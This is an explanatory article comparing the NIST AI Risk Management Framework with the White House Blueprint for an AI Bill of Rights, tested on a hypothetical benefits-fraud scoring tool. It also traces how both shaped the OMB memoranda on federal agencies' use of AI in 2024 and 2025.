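# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

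## Where the two documents came from and what each contains

In late 2022 and early 2023, two parts of the Biden administration issued guidance on how organizations should build and use artificial intelligence. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a white paper that lists five protections people should have whenever an automated system could seriously affect their lives. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published less than four months later, describes a process for finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI systems. The Blueprint takes a rights-based approach, which starts from what each affected person should be able to count on. The AI RMF takes a risk-based approach, in which an organization identifies possible harms, ranks them and decides what to do about them. Both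 documents are voluntary, including for government agencies.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it has tested fingerprint recognition systems since the 1960s. In her testimony *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Elham Tabassi, then head of NIST's trustworthy AI program, described NIST to two House subcommittees as a "non-regulatory agency" that depends on its partnerships with industry, universities and other parts of government. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is part of the Executive Office of the President. Congress created it in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology.

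### Who asked for them, and how each office wrote its own

Congress ordered the AI RMF in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. The act gave NIST two years to work with public and private organizations on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Its text, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, required NIST to supply methods for developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and mitigating its risks. NIST also had to set common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness such as explainability, safety, privacy and fairness, and align the framework with international standards where appropriate. Congress barred NIST from requiring any particular technology product and told it to update the framework periodically.

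No law required the Blueprint. President Biden had asked OSTP for technology policy that would advance equity, and the office chose to respond with a white paper, among other things. A new president can therefore disown the Blueprint quickly, whereas NIST must maintain a framework until Congress repeals that duty, though the law leaves most of the wording to NIST.

NIST began developing the framework in July 2021 with a formal request for information. It then held three workshops, took public comments on a concept paper and two full drafts, and met with many smaller groups before publishing the final version in January 2023. As early as September 2021, *AI Risk Management Framework Is Among Emerging Federal Initiatives on AI* (2021), an article in the law firm newsletter Privacy In Focus, predicted that the framework "may greatly influence" how companies handle AI risk, whether or not it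 was voluntary.

OSTP announced its project in October 2021. The aim, as quoted in EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022), was to clarify "the rights and freedoms we expect data-driven technologies to respect". Over the following year, the office issued its own request for information, opened an email address for comments, and held listening sessions and private meetings. It also ran six panel discussions with outside partners, including the Center for American Progress, the Mozilla Foundation and EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. The speakers on the first panel included a data journalist, a city planning professor and a vice president of TechNet, a technology trade association. OSTP's summary of this process doesn't mention a public draft. People could tell the office their concerns about automated systems, whereas NIST's commenters could respond to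 proposed wording line by line.

The Blueprint's ideas are older than the Biden administration. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace them to 2014, when civil rights groups, journalists and researchers began to examine the potential harms of what was then called "big data". Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint, so this is partly an insider's history. That year, a coalition of civil rights groups published principles that called for fairness, personal control of information and protection from inaccurate data. An Obama White House report warned that data analysis could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in housing, credit, employment and other areas. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica found racial bias in the errors of a pretrial risk assessment, a tool that scores criminal defendants. The same year, researchers proposed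 that developers publish a "social impact statement" for their algorithms. Calls soon followed for algorithmic impact assessments, which the Blueprint recommends.

Companies and then governments followed with their own ethics principles, which overlapped heavily. A 2019 review of 84 such documents found that more than half included transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Friedler and Selbst point out that the Blueprint's five principles match that list fairly closely.

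Both documents are linked to Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020 to set principles for federal agencies' use of AI. NIST later incorporated those principles into the AI RMF, and OSTP described the Blueprint as fully consistent with them.

### What is in the AI RMF

NIST defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for a given set of objectives, produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. NIST gives no formula for combining the two, so an organization may multiply numbers, rank risks as high or low, or rely on written judgment. Consequences can also be good, and part of the framework's purpose is to help organizations find benefits.

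The AI RMF covers possible harm to people (as individuals, communities or a whole society), to organizations, and to ecosystems. A company following it therefore uses one process to assess damage to itself and to the people its system judges. NIST says these risks are hard to measure because experts have not agreed on reliable metrics, laboratory results may not hold in real use, and a developer may not tell its customers how it measured risk. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk properly does not necessarily mean the risk is high or low.

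To answer Congress's request for common definitions, NIST describes a trustworthy AI system by seven characteristics.

| Characteristic | Meaning in the AI RMF |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps performing without failure under expected conditions |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
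| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorized users and withstands attacks and unexpected changes |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the results |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what that output means in context |
| Privacy-enhanced | Its design protects values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal information |
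| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users deal with harmful bias, whether the source is data, institutions or human judgment |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy in any other respect. The characteristics can also conflict. When data are sparse, for instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which affects decisions about fairness. An analysis can show that such a tradeoff exists and how large it is, but resolving it depends on the values at stake. NIST leaves that choice to the organization and asks only that it be transparent and justifiable.

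The practical part of the framework, which NIST calls the Core, has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short description of an outcome.

Govern covers organization-wide policies, training and responsibilities. Under subcategory Govern 1.3, for example, the organization has procedures for deciding how much risk management a system needs, given the organization's risk tolerance. Map covers a system's context, meaning its purpose, its users and the people it might affect. Under Map 5.1, the organization documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outside the development team.

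In Measure, the organization tests the system and tracks its performance. Measure 2.11, the subcategory for fairness and bias, calls for an evaluation with documented results but doesn't specify a test or a passing score. In Manage, the organization decides how to act on what it has learned. Manage 1.3 calls for a planned response to each high-priority risk, and the options are to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it.

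NIST expects most users of the framework to put the Govern function in place first and then move to Map, but they may perform the functions in any order, repeat them, and select only the subcategories that suit their resources. A separate online Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. An organization can also write a "profile" that adapts the framework to a particular use, such as hiring.

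Much then depends on risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organization is prepared to accept to achieve its aims. NIST does not prescribe it. Laws, regulations and industry norms may set limits, and where no guidelines exist, the organization should define a reasonable tolerance for itself. NIST does say that if a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment should stop safely until someone can bring the risk under control. Even then, the organization usually decides. NIST also had no evidence yet that the process makes AI systems more trustworthy, and it left that evaluation to future work.

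### What is in the Blueprint

The AI RMF speaks mainly to those who design, build, deploy and test AI. OSTP wrote the Blueprint's principles to "you", the person on the receiving end. In its launch post of October 4, 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy suggested that workers could use the document to press for better conditions, and that parents could take it to school administrators as a set of questions. The five principles are as follows:

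- Safe and effective systems. Developers should consult affected communities, test a system before release and monitor it afterward. Deciding not to deploy it, or withdrawing it, must be a real possibility.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections. Systems should not contribute to unjustified different treatment or impacts based on race, sex, age, disability or any other characteristic that the law protects. Designers should check for equity problems early, test for disparities and look for proxies, meaning data that stand in for a characteristic such as race.
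- Data privacy. A system should collect only the data strictly necessary for its context, and people should have a say over how others use their data. Continuous surveillance has no place in schools, workplaces or housing where it is likely to limit people's rights or opportunities.
- Notice and explanation. People should know that an automated system is in use, who is responsible for it, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
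- Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback. People should be able to opt out in favor of a human "where appropriate", and to reach a person who can fix an error or hear an appeal.

Under OSTP's two-part test, the Blueprint covers (1) automated systems that (2) have the potential to "meaningfully impact" people in at least one of three areas: civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; equal opportunities, as in education, housing, credit and employment; and access to critical resources or services, such as healthcare and government benefits. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) later used very similar terms in its rules for federal agencies.

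"Automated system" is a broader term than AI. It covers any software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes or to make or aid decisions, and excludes only background infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage. A spreadsheet that ranks housing applicants by a fixed formula would qualify. OSTP chose the broader term because technical definitions of AI keep changing and because simpler tools can do the same harm.

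Most of the document is a technical companion that gives, for each principle, the reasons for it, what to expect of an automated system, and examples from existing law and practice. The reasons are mostly cases, such as a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of hospitals had installed. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer claimed and wore staff out with false alarms. The expectations are more concrete than the principles. Testing should mirror real conditions as closely as possible, and the system should perform at least as well as the people or procedures already doing the job. If a system in use disadvantages a protected group, the organization should document the disparity and justify any continued use. For high-stakes decisions, such as those in criminal justice, it should use only models transparent enough for people to explain their full behavior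 in advance. Many of these expectations are demanding, but few include numerical thresholds. OSTP meant them as a starting point for more detailed standards in each sector.

The Blueprint has a full page of legal disclaimer before its main text, where OSTP wrote that the document is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It does not change any statute or regulation, require anyone to comply, or create a right that a person could enforce against the government in court. Some of the protections already exist in law, such as the ban on discrimination in civil rights statutes, but OSTP acknowledged that others would need new laws or policies.

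The Blueprint covers police technology, but its disclaimer further limits how the principles apply to law enforcement. OSTP's examples of covered systems include predictive policing, license plate readers, real-time facial recognition and ankle monitors. The companion describes an algorithm that repeatedly sent officers to neighborhoods they already patrolled, even when crime was higher elsewhere. Under the disclaimer, however, the principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement, national security and intelligence work. Giving people notice of a system "may not be appropriate" where it would expose police sources or methods, and agencies may use "alternate mechanisms" of their own to protect civil rights.

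The Blueprint is not binding, so the exception lowered the standard OSTP was asking the police to meet but did not free them from any legal duty. A landlord who screens tenants with an undisclosed algorithm falls short of the notice principle, but a police department that does not disclose its use of facial recognition can point to the disclaimer. OSTP answered that federal agencies are still subject to courts, privacy and civil liberties oversight, and existing policies such as Executive Order 13960, but those safeguards were already in place when the office collected its examples of harm.

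## Whether the two documents conflict, tested on one system

In January 2023, two House committee chairmen told the White House that the Blueprint and the AI RMF contradicted each other. Two pieces of guidance strictly conflict if an organization cannot follow one without departing from the other. They can also differ in milder ways, such as stressing different harms or leaving readers unsure which one to use. Applying both documents to a single system helps distinguish a strict conflict from these milder differences.

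### A fraud tool at a benefits agency

In this hypothetical example, a federal agency that pays benefits buys a tool that scores every application for signs of fraud. The tool flags high-scoring applications, and the agency holds those payments until an investigator reviews the file. The tool flags 12% of applicants in group A and 6% in group B.

Suppose that 10,000 people apply from each group and that one in ten flagged applications in each group is fraudulent. The tool then delays payment to 1,080 honest applicants in group A and 540 in group B. The tool treats the groups alike by one common measure of fairness, because a flag is equally likely to be right in either group, but it fails another because an honest applicant in group A is about twice as likely to have their payment delayed.

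Under the AI RMF, the agency identifies the laws that apply to the tool, including civil rights law (Govern 1.1), and then determines and records its risk tolerance (Map 1.5). Say it decides that flag rates may differ by up to a factor of three as long as the tool saves more money than it costs. It records the financial costs of likely errors and their other harms, such as the stress of a missed rent payment (Map 3.2). It evaluates the tool for bias, using whichever measure of fairness it prefers, and documents the two flag rates (Measure 2.11). Finally, it decides whether the tool achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1). The disparity is within the agency's tolerance, so it may deploy the tool. Another agency that had set its limit at a factor of 1.25 would have to fix the tool or give it up, and both agencies would have followed the framework.

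In the NIST framework, Measure 3.3 calls for a process through which affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes, and Manage 4.1 includes appeal and override in the plan for monitoring a system after deployment. But no subcategory calls for telling applicants that a tool flagged them, and people who don't know about a tool are unlikely to appeal.

The Blueprint covers the tool because it affects access to government benefits. OSTP wanted organizations to test for disparities with a broad set of measures, including parity between groups and calibration, so the agency should see both results above. It should then document the disparity and its justification for any continued use of the tool. If the disparity could cause meaningful harm, the agency should reduce it, for example by comparing several models and choosing the one with the least adverse impact. If it cannot reduce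 the disparity adequately, it should reconsider using the tool.

OSTP also asked organizations to check what a system actually predicts. Fraud is hard to observe, so the vendor may have trained the tool on records of whom investigators pursued. In that case the higher flag rate in group A might reflect the investigators' habits more than any difference in fraud.

The Blueprint also gives applicants a larger part in the process. The agency should tell them that it uses the tool and name the vendor that designed it and the office that runs it. They should get an explanation with the decision or soon afterward, although the agency may simplify it to avoid helping people cheat. They should also be able to reach a person who can reconsider the case. OSTP based these expectations on real cases. In one, a state cut off an older client's home care under Medicaid, and the client's lawyer could not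 find out why until a witness said in court that the state had adopted a new eligibility algorithm.

The first agency could stop after recording the disparity if it followed only the AI RMF. Under the Blueprint, it would also have to try to reduce the disparity, justify what remained and inform the applicants. The AI RMF allows those extra steps, because NIST lets an organization accept a risk but never tells it to. The two documents therefore don't logically conflict, at least in this example, and the agency could satisfy both by adopting the Blueprint's expectations as its risk tolerance and using NIST's process to carry them out.

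### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The two agencies reached opposite decisions because each set its own limits. NIST states that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Friedler and Selbst conclude that an organization with a high risk tolerance can successfully implement the framework while taking few or no steps to manage risk. They contrast this with the Blueprint, in which OSTP named specific impacts that call for protection. Friedler co-authored the Blueprint and so has a stake in the comparison, but anyone can check the argument against NIST's public text.

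Several passages in the NIST framework count against their conclusion. NIST describes the framework as "rights-preserving", expects an organization's risk tolerance to be lawful and reasonable, and calls for a halt when risk is unacceptable. If the fraud tool were leaving families without money for food, the agency would have trouble arguing that this last provision did not apply.

These limits are weak, however. NIST does not define "rights-preserving" or list the rights it has in mind. Its examples of unacceptable risk are extreme, so a three-week delay in paying a benefit might not qualify. The organization also decides for itself whether a risk is unacceptable. Other parts of the framework depend on the organization's own risk tolerance too. Under Measure 2.6, a system is safe enough to deploy only if its remaining risk does not exceed that tolerance. Under Measure 1.3, the organization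 consults affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an agency that tolerates more risk may also consult fewer of the people who bear it.

Friedler and Selbst are therefore right about how an organization may treat a risk once it has found one. But their phrase "few or no steps" is too strong for an agency that applies the whole Core. Such an agency has to test for bias, record the results and set up a way to appeal, however much risk it tolerates. An inspector general could later learn from those records that the agency knew of the disparity and chose to accept it. But NIST also allows organizations to select only some of the subcategories, and one that skipped Measure 2.11 might have no such record.

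The Blueprint also does not set a maximum disparity or say how strong a justification for continued use must be. OSTP wanted protective measures to be in proportion to the actual or possible harm, so its approach is partly risk-based too. The Blueprint's disclaimer says that applying the principles may not be appropriate given how agencies use automated systems to achieve their missions, and a benefits agency might try to rely on that.

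The main difference is that under the Blueprint, a harmful disparity is a problem whatever the agency thinks of it, and the agency must explain why it is keeping the tool. Under the AI RMF, whether the disparity is a problem depends largely on the agency's own risk tolerance.

### The contradictions alleged in Congress

Frank Lucas and James Comer, the Republican chairmen of the House science and oversight committees, sent their letter to OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar. The House Science Committee's *Press Releases* page lists it under January 20, 2023. Their staff had spoken with OSTP in December, according to Akin Gump's *House GOP Leaders Voice Concerns about Conflicting Guidance on AI* (2023). MeriTalk quoted the chairmen as writing that the Blueprint conflicted with the AI RMF "in numerous instances on fundamental issues". Their examples were the definition of AI and the principles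 of trustworthiness. NIST did not publish the final AI RMF until January 26, so the chairmen were comparing the Blueprint with a draft.

The letter contained 17 questions, with answers due by January 31. Some were about policy goals and collaborators. The chairmen also asked whether OSTP had coordinated with NIST, whether it had developed the Blueprint through repeated rounds of consultation, and whether it meant to promote the document as a model for federal, state and local governments (Edwards, 2023, *House Lawmakers Present List of Questions to OSTP*).

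FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin* made Prabhakar's reply public that summer. "These documents are not contradictory," she wrote, and defended them on definitions and intellectual property. Lucas answered that any discrepancies "can create confusion for industry". That is a weaker complaint than the letter's, since two documents can confuse readers without contradicting each other.

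Prabhakar was right about the definitions. NIST defines an AI system as "an engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs such as predictions. OSTP did not define AI, so it could not have contradicted NIST's definition. It defined the broader term "automated system", in a definition that begins with "any system, software, or process that uses computation". The FedScoop report *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework* made the contrast harder to follow by printing the Blueprint's term as "autonomous systems", which suggests machines that act without people. OSTP's term also covers a tool that only advises an investigator.

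The two definitions cover different systems. If the benefits agency replaced its tool with a fixed rule, such as flagging any claim from an address with three other claimants, the Blueprint would still apply but the AI RMF might not. A model that classifies galaxies is an AI system under NIST's definition, but it falls outside the Blueprint because it has no meaningful effect on anyone's rights.

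Nicole Foster, who directed AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told FedScoop that the documents "don't even define things the same way". She was unsure this mattered much while both were voluntary, but said definitions really matter once rules create binding requirements or liability. Legislators have still not settled on one approach. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) groups nearly all definitions of AI in existing and proposed laws into four families. One comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, and emphasizes what a system can do. NIST adapted its definition partly from the OECD's. Another comes from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed US law, and depends on a system's effect on decisions, much like the Blueprint's test.

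NIST's *Crosswalk*, a draft for public comment, matches the AI RMF's seven trustworthiness characteristics to terms in the Blueprint and three other documents. The Blueprint's entries are below, with the longer ones shortened.

| AI RMF characteristic | Matching terms in the Blueprint |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Validity, accuracy, reliability |
| Safe | Safe and effective |
| Secure and resilient | Secure |
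| Accountable and transparent | Accountability, transparency |
| Explainable and interpretable | Notice and explanation |
| Privacy-enhanced | Data privacy |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Algorithmic discrimination protections, equity assessment in design, accessibility |
| No counterpart | Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback |

NIST's draft has no row for the last principle, so the table above adds one to show the gap. The gap is smaller than it looks because NIST compared only the characteristics and left out the Core. Measure 3.3 and Manage 4.1 in the Core provide for appeals and overrides, but the Core doesn't give applicants the option of having a person handle their claim from the start. Some of the matches are also looser than the table suggests. For example, NIST pairs explainability with "notice and explanation", but an agency can buy an explainable tool and never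 tell applicants about it.

The two documents come closest to contradicting each other on models that are accurate but opaque. NIST leaves the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability to the organization. OSTP wanted only fully transparent models where the consequences are high or the public expects extensive oversight, as in some government settings. If the benefits agency's most accurate tool were opaque, the agency could justify keeping it under the AI RMF but probably not under the Blueprint. NIST describes accurate but opaque systems as "undesirable", and here too it permits the choice without requiring it, so an agency that chose a transparent model would comply with both documents.

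The texts again agree more than they differ on intellectual property. OSTP wanted independent evaluators, including journalists and outside auditors, to have access to a system consistent with the law, such as intellectual property law. NIST says efforts to increase transparency should consider the need to safeguard proprietary information. Prabhakar wrote that both documents propose such safeguards for evaluators' access, which goes slightly beyond NIST's passage because that passage is about transparency in general.

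The Blueprint asks vendors to give up more secrecy than the AI RMF does. It says evaluators should have "genuine, unfiltered access to the full system" and calls for some confidentiality to be waived, with protection against unwarranted disclosure. One of its examples of the principles in practice is an Idaho law on pretrial risk assessments. The law opens the records used to build such a tool to public inspection and prevents anyone from invoking trade secrecy to withhold them from a party to a criminal case. If the vendor of the fraud tool refused to let outsiders examine it, the agency could accept this more easily under the AI RMF than under the Blueprint.

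The remaining criticism came from an expert on AI regulation, who told FedScoop anonymously that the Blueprint fails to distinguish the companies that originate AI systems from those that deploy them, with serious implications for liability. This is partly true. The Blueprint often addresses "designers, developers, and deployers" together, without dividing the work among them. In some places it does separate them. For example, it makes the organization deploying or using a system responsible for monitoring the deployed system for discrimination.

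NIST describes the roles in more detail, listing separate tasks for design, development, deployment and operation. It warns that a deployer may not recognize risks that its own use of a model creates. But it says that everyone in these roles shares responsibility for a trustworthy system, and it does not assign liability. If the fraud tool's disparity came from the vendor's training data, neither document would settle whether the vendor or the agency should pay to correct it.

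### Process, authority and the case for using both

Some critics objected to how OSTP had written the Blueprint. Lucas and Comer contrasted OSTP's year of collecting input with NIST's longer and more open process, which included multiple public drafts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) had complained to Prabhakar in October that OSTP's work lacked openness and that its only formal request for information was about biometrics. This criticism is partly fair, because companies had no proposed text to respond to. That may help explain why some of them found the Blueprint's terms vague, but it is not evidence that those terms contradict NIST's.

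The Chamber also called the definition of an automated system "extremely broad". That is fair, although OSTP narrowed the Blueprint's scope by requiring a potential effect on rights, opportunities or access. The Chamber argued that giving independent evaluators access was pointless while there were no standards for auditing AI. This is a practical problem for both documents, since NIST also reports a lack of agreed methods for measuring risk. But the Chamber left out the words about intellectual property law when it quoted the passage on evaluators. Finally, it objected that OSTP had conflated data privacy with AI. If that is a mistake, NIST made a similar one by including privacy among its seven characteristics.

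The administration answered that the documents served different purposes. At the launch of the AI RMF, six days after the chairmen's letter, Alondra Nelson, a senior OSTP official, called the two "complementary frameworks" and said NIST had been "at the table" while OSTP developed the Blueprint. She said the Blueprint set out practices for one category of risk, the threat that automated systems pose to people's rights. FedScoop's *White House science policy chief* quotes her as saying that OSTP had in turn given "extensive input and insight" into the AI RMF. The texts are consistent with her account, since the Blueprint describes NIST's framework, then unfinished, as one way to put its first principle, safe and effective systems, into practice.

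Some outside experts had already argued that the Blueprint needed NIST's work, because organizations find bias and privacy risks through impact assessments and NIST had not yet finished its guidance on those. FedScoop's *AI ‘Bill of Rights’ must be accompanied by NIST risk management framework* reported this argument just after the Blueprint came out. Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that NIST staff had attended the Blueprint's launch. She called the Blueprint "the beginning of a process" and said agencies could do much more than OSTP, which had only an advisory role.

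Even if the two documents are complementary, a vendor selling the fraud tool would have to read both, work out where their terms overlap, and guess which one its customers would ask about. The science committee's communications director, Heather Vaughan, told FedScoop that competing guidance could "muddy the waters". She wanted the White House to say clearly that NIST's framework was the one for industry and government to use. Her request to rank the documents would have made sense even if they agreed on every point.

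OSTP intended the Blueprint to inform policy decisions where existing law or policy did not already provide guidance, but it did not say whether a voluntary framework like NIST's counted as guidance. Neither OSTP nor NIST could require anyone to follow its document, so the benefits agency in the example could have used one, both or neither until OMB issued binding rules for federal agencies in 2024.

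## How rules for federal agencies combined the two

*Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024) examined how federal agencies responded to the nonbinding Blueprint. The researchers began reviewing the public records of the 15 federal departments in October 2023, a year after the Blueprint's release. Five (Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs) had mentioned the Blueprint by name. Twelve had done work since its release that matched at least one of its principles.

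The researchers could not tie that work to the Blueprint, and much of it had begun earlier. The Department of Health and Human Services had published an AI strategy in January 2021, for example, and NIST had started on the AI RMF that July. The Treasury appointed a responsible AI official two months after the Blueprint came out, but did so to comply with Executive Order 13960. Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint had a "limited to non-existent impact" across the departments. Their evidence cannot show that it had none, because they relied on public documents and, as they acknowledge, officials who drew on the Blueprint had no reason to cite it. Still, their examples suggest that departments responded more readily to binding orders than to the Blueprint.

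### The 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum

President Biden gave such an order on October 30, 2023. Executive Order 14110, as Friedler and Selbst quote it, directed OMB to set minimum risk management practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. These were to include, where appropriate, six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and the AI RMF:

- consulting the public
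- assessing the quality of data
- assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination
- giving notice that AI is in use
- monitoring and evaluating AI continuously after deployment
- granting human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions made using AI

OMB published a draft two days later. It accepted public comments until December 5, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which responds to those comments. The public could therefore comment on the draft's wording, as it could with the AI RMF but not with the Blueprint. OMB also had authority from Congress, which had directed it in laws passed in 2020 and 2022 to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI.

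OMB issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, as memorandum M-24-10 on March 28, 2024. It defined two categories of AI, and a system could belong to both. AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if its output could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

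OMB listed uses that it presumed to be in each category, such as running the safety-critical functions of an electrical grid or screening job applicants. Every agency now had to have a chief AI officer, and only that officer could decide that a listed use did not belong in its category. The decision required a documented risk assessment.

An agency had to assess the purpose, expected benefits, risks and data of AI in either category, and test it in realistic conditions. Someone who had not helped develop the system then had to review the results. Once the AI was in use, the agency had to monitor it, review it at least once a year, train its operators and provide human oversight of consequential actions. It also had to describe the system to the public in plain language.

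Agencies had further duties when they used rights-impacting AI. They had to check whether the model might use proxies for protected characteristics, test for significant disparities between demographic groups, and mitigate harmful disparities. They also had to consult affected communities and notify individuals when AI led to an adverse decision about them. Where feasible, they had to offer those individuals human review of the decision and a way to opt out of the AI and deal with a person instead.

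If a system did not meet these requirements by December 1, 2024, the agency had to stop using it until it did. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year. A chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices, and the memorandum did not cover AI in national security systems.

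### What OMB took from each document

Friedler and Selbst trace much of the memorandum to the Blueprint by comparing their wording. OMB's definition of rights-impacting AI lists the same three groups of interests as the Blueprint's scope test, in nearly the same words. In both documents, testing "should follow domain-specific best practices, when available", under conditions as close as possible to those of actual use. The phrase "fallback and escalation system", which OMB used for human review, also comes from the Blueprint.

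OMB narrowed the Blueprint's scope, however. OSTP covered any automated system with the potential to meaningfully affect people, while OMB required the AI's output to be a principal basis for a decision or action. OMB also excluded systems that only follow rules written by people. The Blueprint would therefore cover a benefits system programmed to flag every claim from an address with three other claimants, but the memorandum would not. A simple statistical model trained on past claims would count under the memorandum, because OMB specified that no system was too simple to qualify.

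The testing standards differed as well. OSTP wanted a system to perform at least as well as the people or procedures already doing the job, while OMB required agencies to show that the AI would achieve its expected benefits and that they had sufficiently mitigated its risks. OSTP also wanted evaluators to have full access to a system, but OMB let an agency without access to a vendor's code test the product by observing its outputs.

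Data privacy, one of the Blueprint's five principles, did not become a separate minimum practice. Friedler and Selbst report anecdotally that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 was already sufficient. They add that a different part of OMB handles privacy.

OMB went further than the Blueprint on law enforcement. The Blueprint stated in a disclaimer that its principles did not limit lawful police activity. OMB presumed that crime forecasting, license plate readers and facial recognition were rights-impacting, so federal police agencies had to assess and test them. However, it let agencies delay notice during an active investigation and did not require them to offer an opt-out from AI used solely in a criminal investigation.

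The AI RMF's contribution is harder to trace. Friedler and Selbst present no matching sentences from it, and OMB named both documents only as sources of "additional best practices" that it encouraged agencies to adopt. The memorandum resembles the AI RMF mainly in structure. An agency following the memorandum put an official in charge, described the system and the people it affected, tested it, and decided whether to mitigate its risks or stop using it. These steps roughly match NIST's sequence of Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The Blueprint also includes testing and monitoring, so the resemblance alone does not prove that OMB took these steps from NIST.

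Under the AI RMF, an organization decides how much risk to tolerate. OMB made part of that decision for agencies. It named the effects that mattered and required agencies to stop using AI for decisions if they could not adequately mitigate a risk of unlawful discrimination. Agencies still had to judge what mitigation was adequate and when other risks exceeded "an acceptable level".

### The 2025 replacement

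President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and ordered a revision of the memorandum, which OMB replaced with M-25-21 on April 3, 2025. Lynne Parker, a senior OSTP official, said the new White House policies on AI use and procurement would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" (White House, 2025).

OMB merged the two categories into one, called high-impact AI. The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights, access to services, health, safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB kept most of the practices, as the table below shows.

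| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment and independent review | Required | Required, with a signature from the person accepting the risk |
| Monitoring | Required, with human review at least once a year | Required, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Operator training and human oversight | Required | Required |
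| Public feedback | For rights-impacting AI, including consultation with affected communities | Where appropriate |
| Testing for disparities between demographic groups | For rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement |
| Notice to people adversely affected | For rights-impacting AI | Not required |
| Human review and appeal | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | When appropriate |
| Opt-out in favor of a human | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Not required |
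| Stopping non-compliant AI | After December 1, 2024 | After April 3, 2026 |

The new memorandum also gave agencies more ways to avoid the requirements. Small, short pilot programs became exempt if the chief AI officer certified them. Another official could now decide that a listed use was not high-impact if they notified the chief AI officer in writing, although the chief AI officer could overrule the decision. OMB also dropped some uses from the list, including election infrastructure and various education tools, and no longer named the Blueprint or the AI RMF in the passage where it had recommended them.

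### The fraud tool under both memoranda

The minimum practices in both versions would apply to the fraud tool in the earlier example, because OMB listed detecting fraud in government services each time. That tool delays payment to twice as many honest applicants in group A as in group B, a difference within the agency's own tolerance. Suppose the groups are defined by race.

Under the 2024 memorandum, the agency would have to test whether the tool performed significantly differently for each group. OMB gave precision, the share of flags that are correct, as one example of performance. The tool's precision is the same for both groups, so an agency that measured only precision would find no disparity. But OMB also required agencies to mitigate disparities that led to harmful bias or decreased equity. Delaying twice as many honest people in one group would probably qualify, even if the agency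 itself considered that tolerable.

The agency would probably also have to notify applicants whose payments it held, since one of OMB's examples of an adverse action was "deeming a transaction fraudulent". The notice would have to tell them how to contact the agency and, where applicable, explain their right to appeal. But they could not opt out, because OMB exempted AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud.

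Under the 2025 memorandum, the agency must still test the tool, document the tool's potential effects on civil rights and describe how the agency plans to mitigate negative ones, such as unlawful discrimination. The official who accepts the risk could leave the disparity in place after concluding that it was lawful. Applicants are still entitled to human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. But OMB no longer requires the agency to tell them that AI contributed to the delay, and the AI RMF doesn't require it either.

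### How much changed

Friedler and Selbst nevertheless find the continuity between the two memoranda more notable than the changes. The later memorandum kept the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public inventories of AI uses and the duty to stop using non-compliant systems. The main changes they see are a further move toward risk regulation and a lower priority for equity and discrimination. They cite the loss of individual notice and the opt-out as evidence of the move toward risk regulation. The required signature from whoever accepts the risk supports their reading, since accepting a risk is one of NIST's standard responses.

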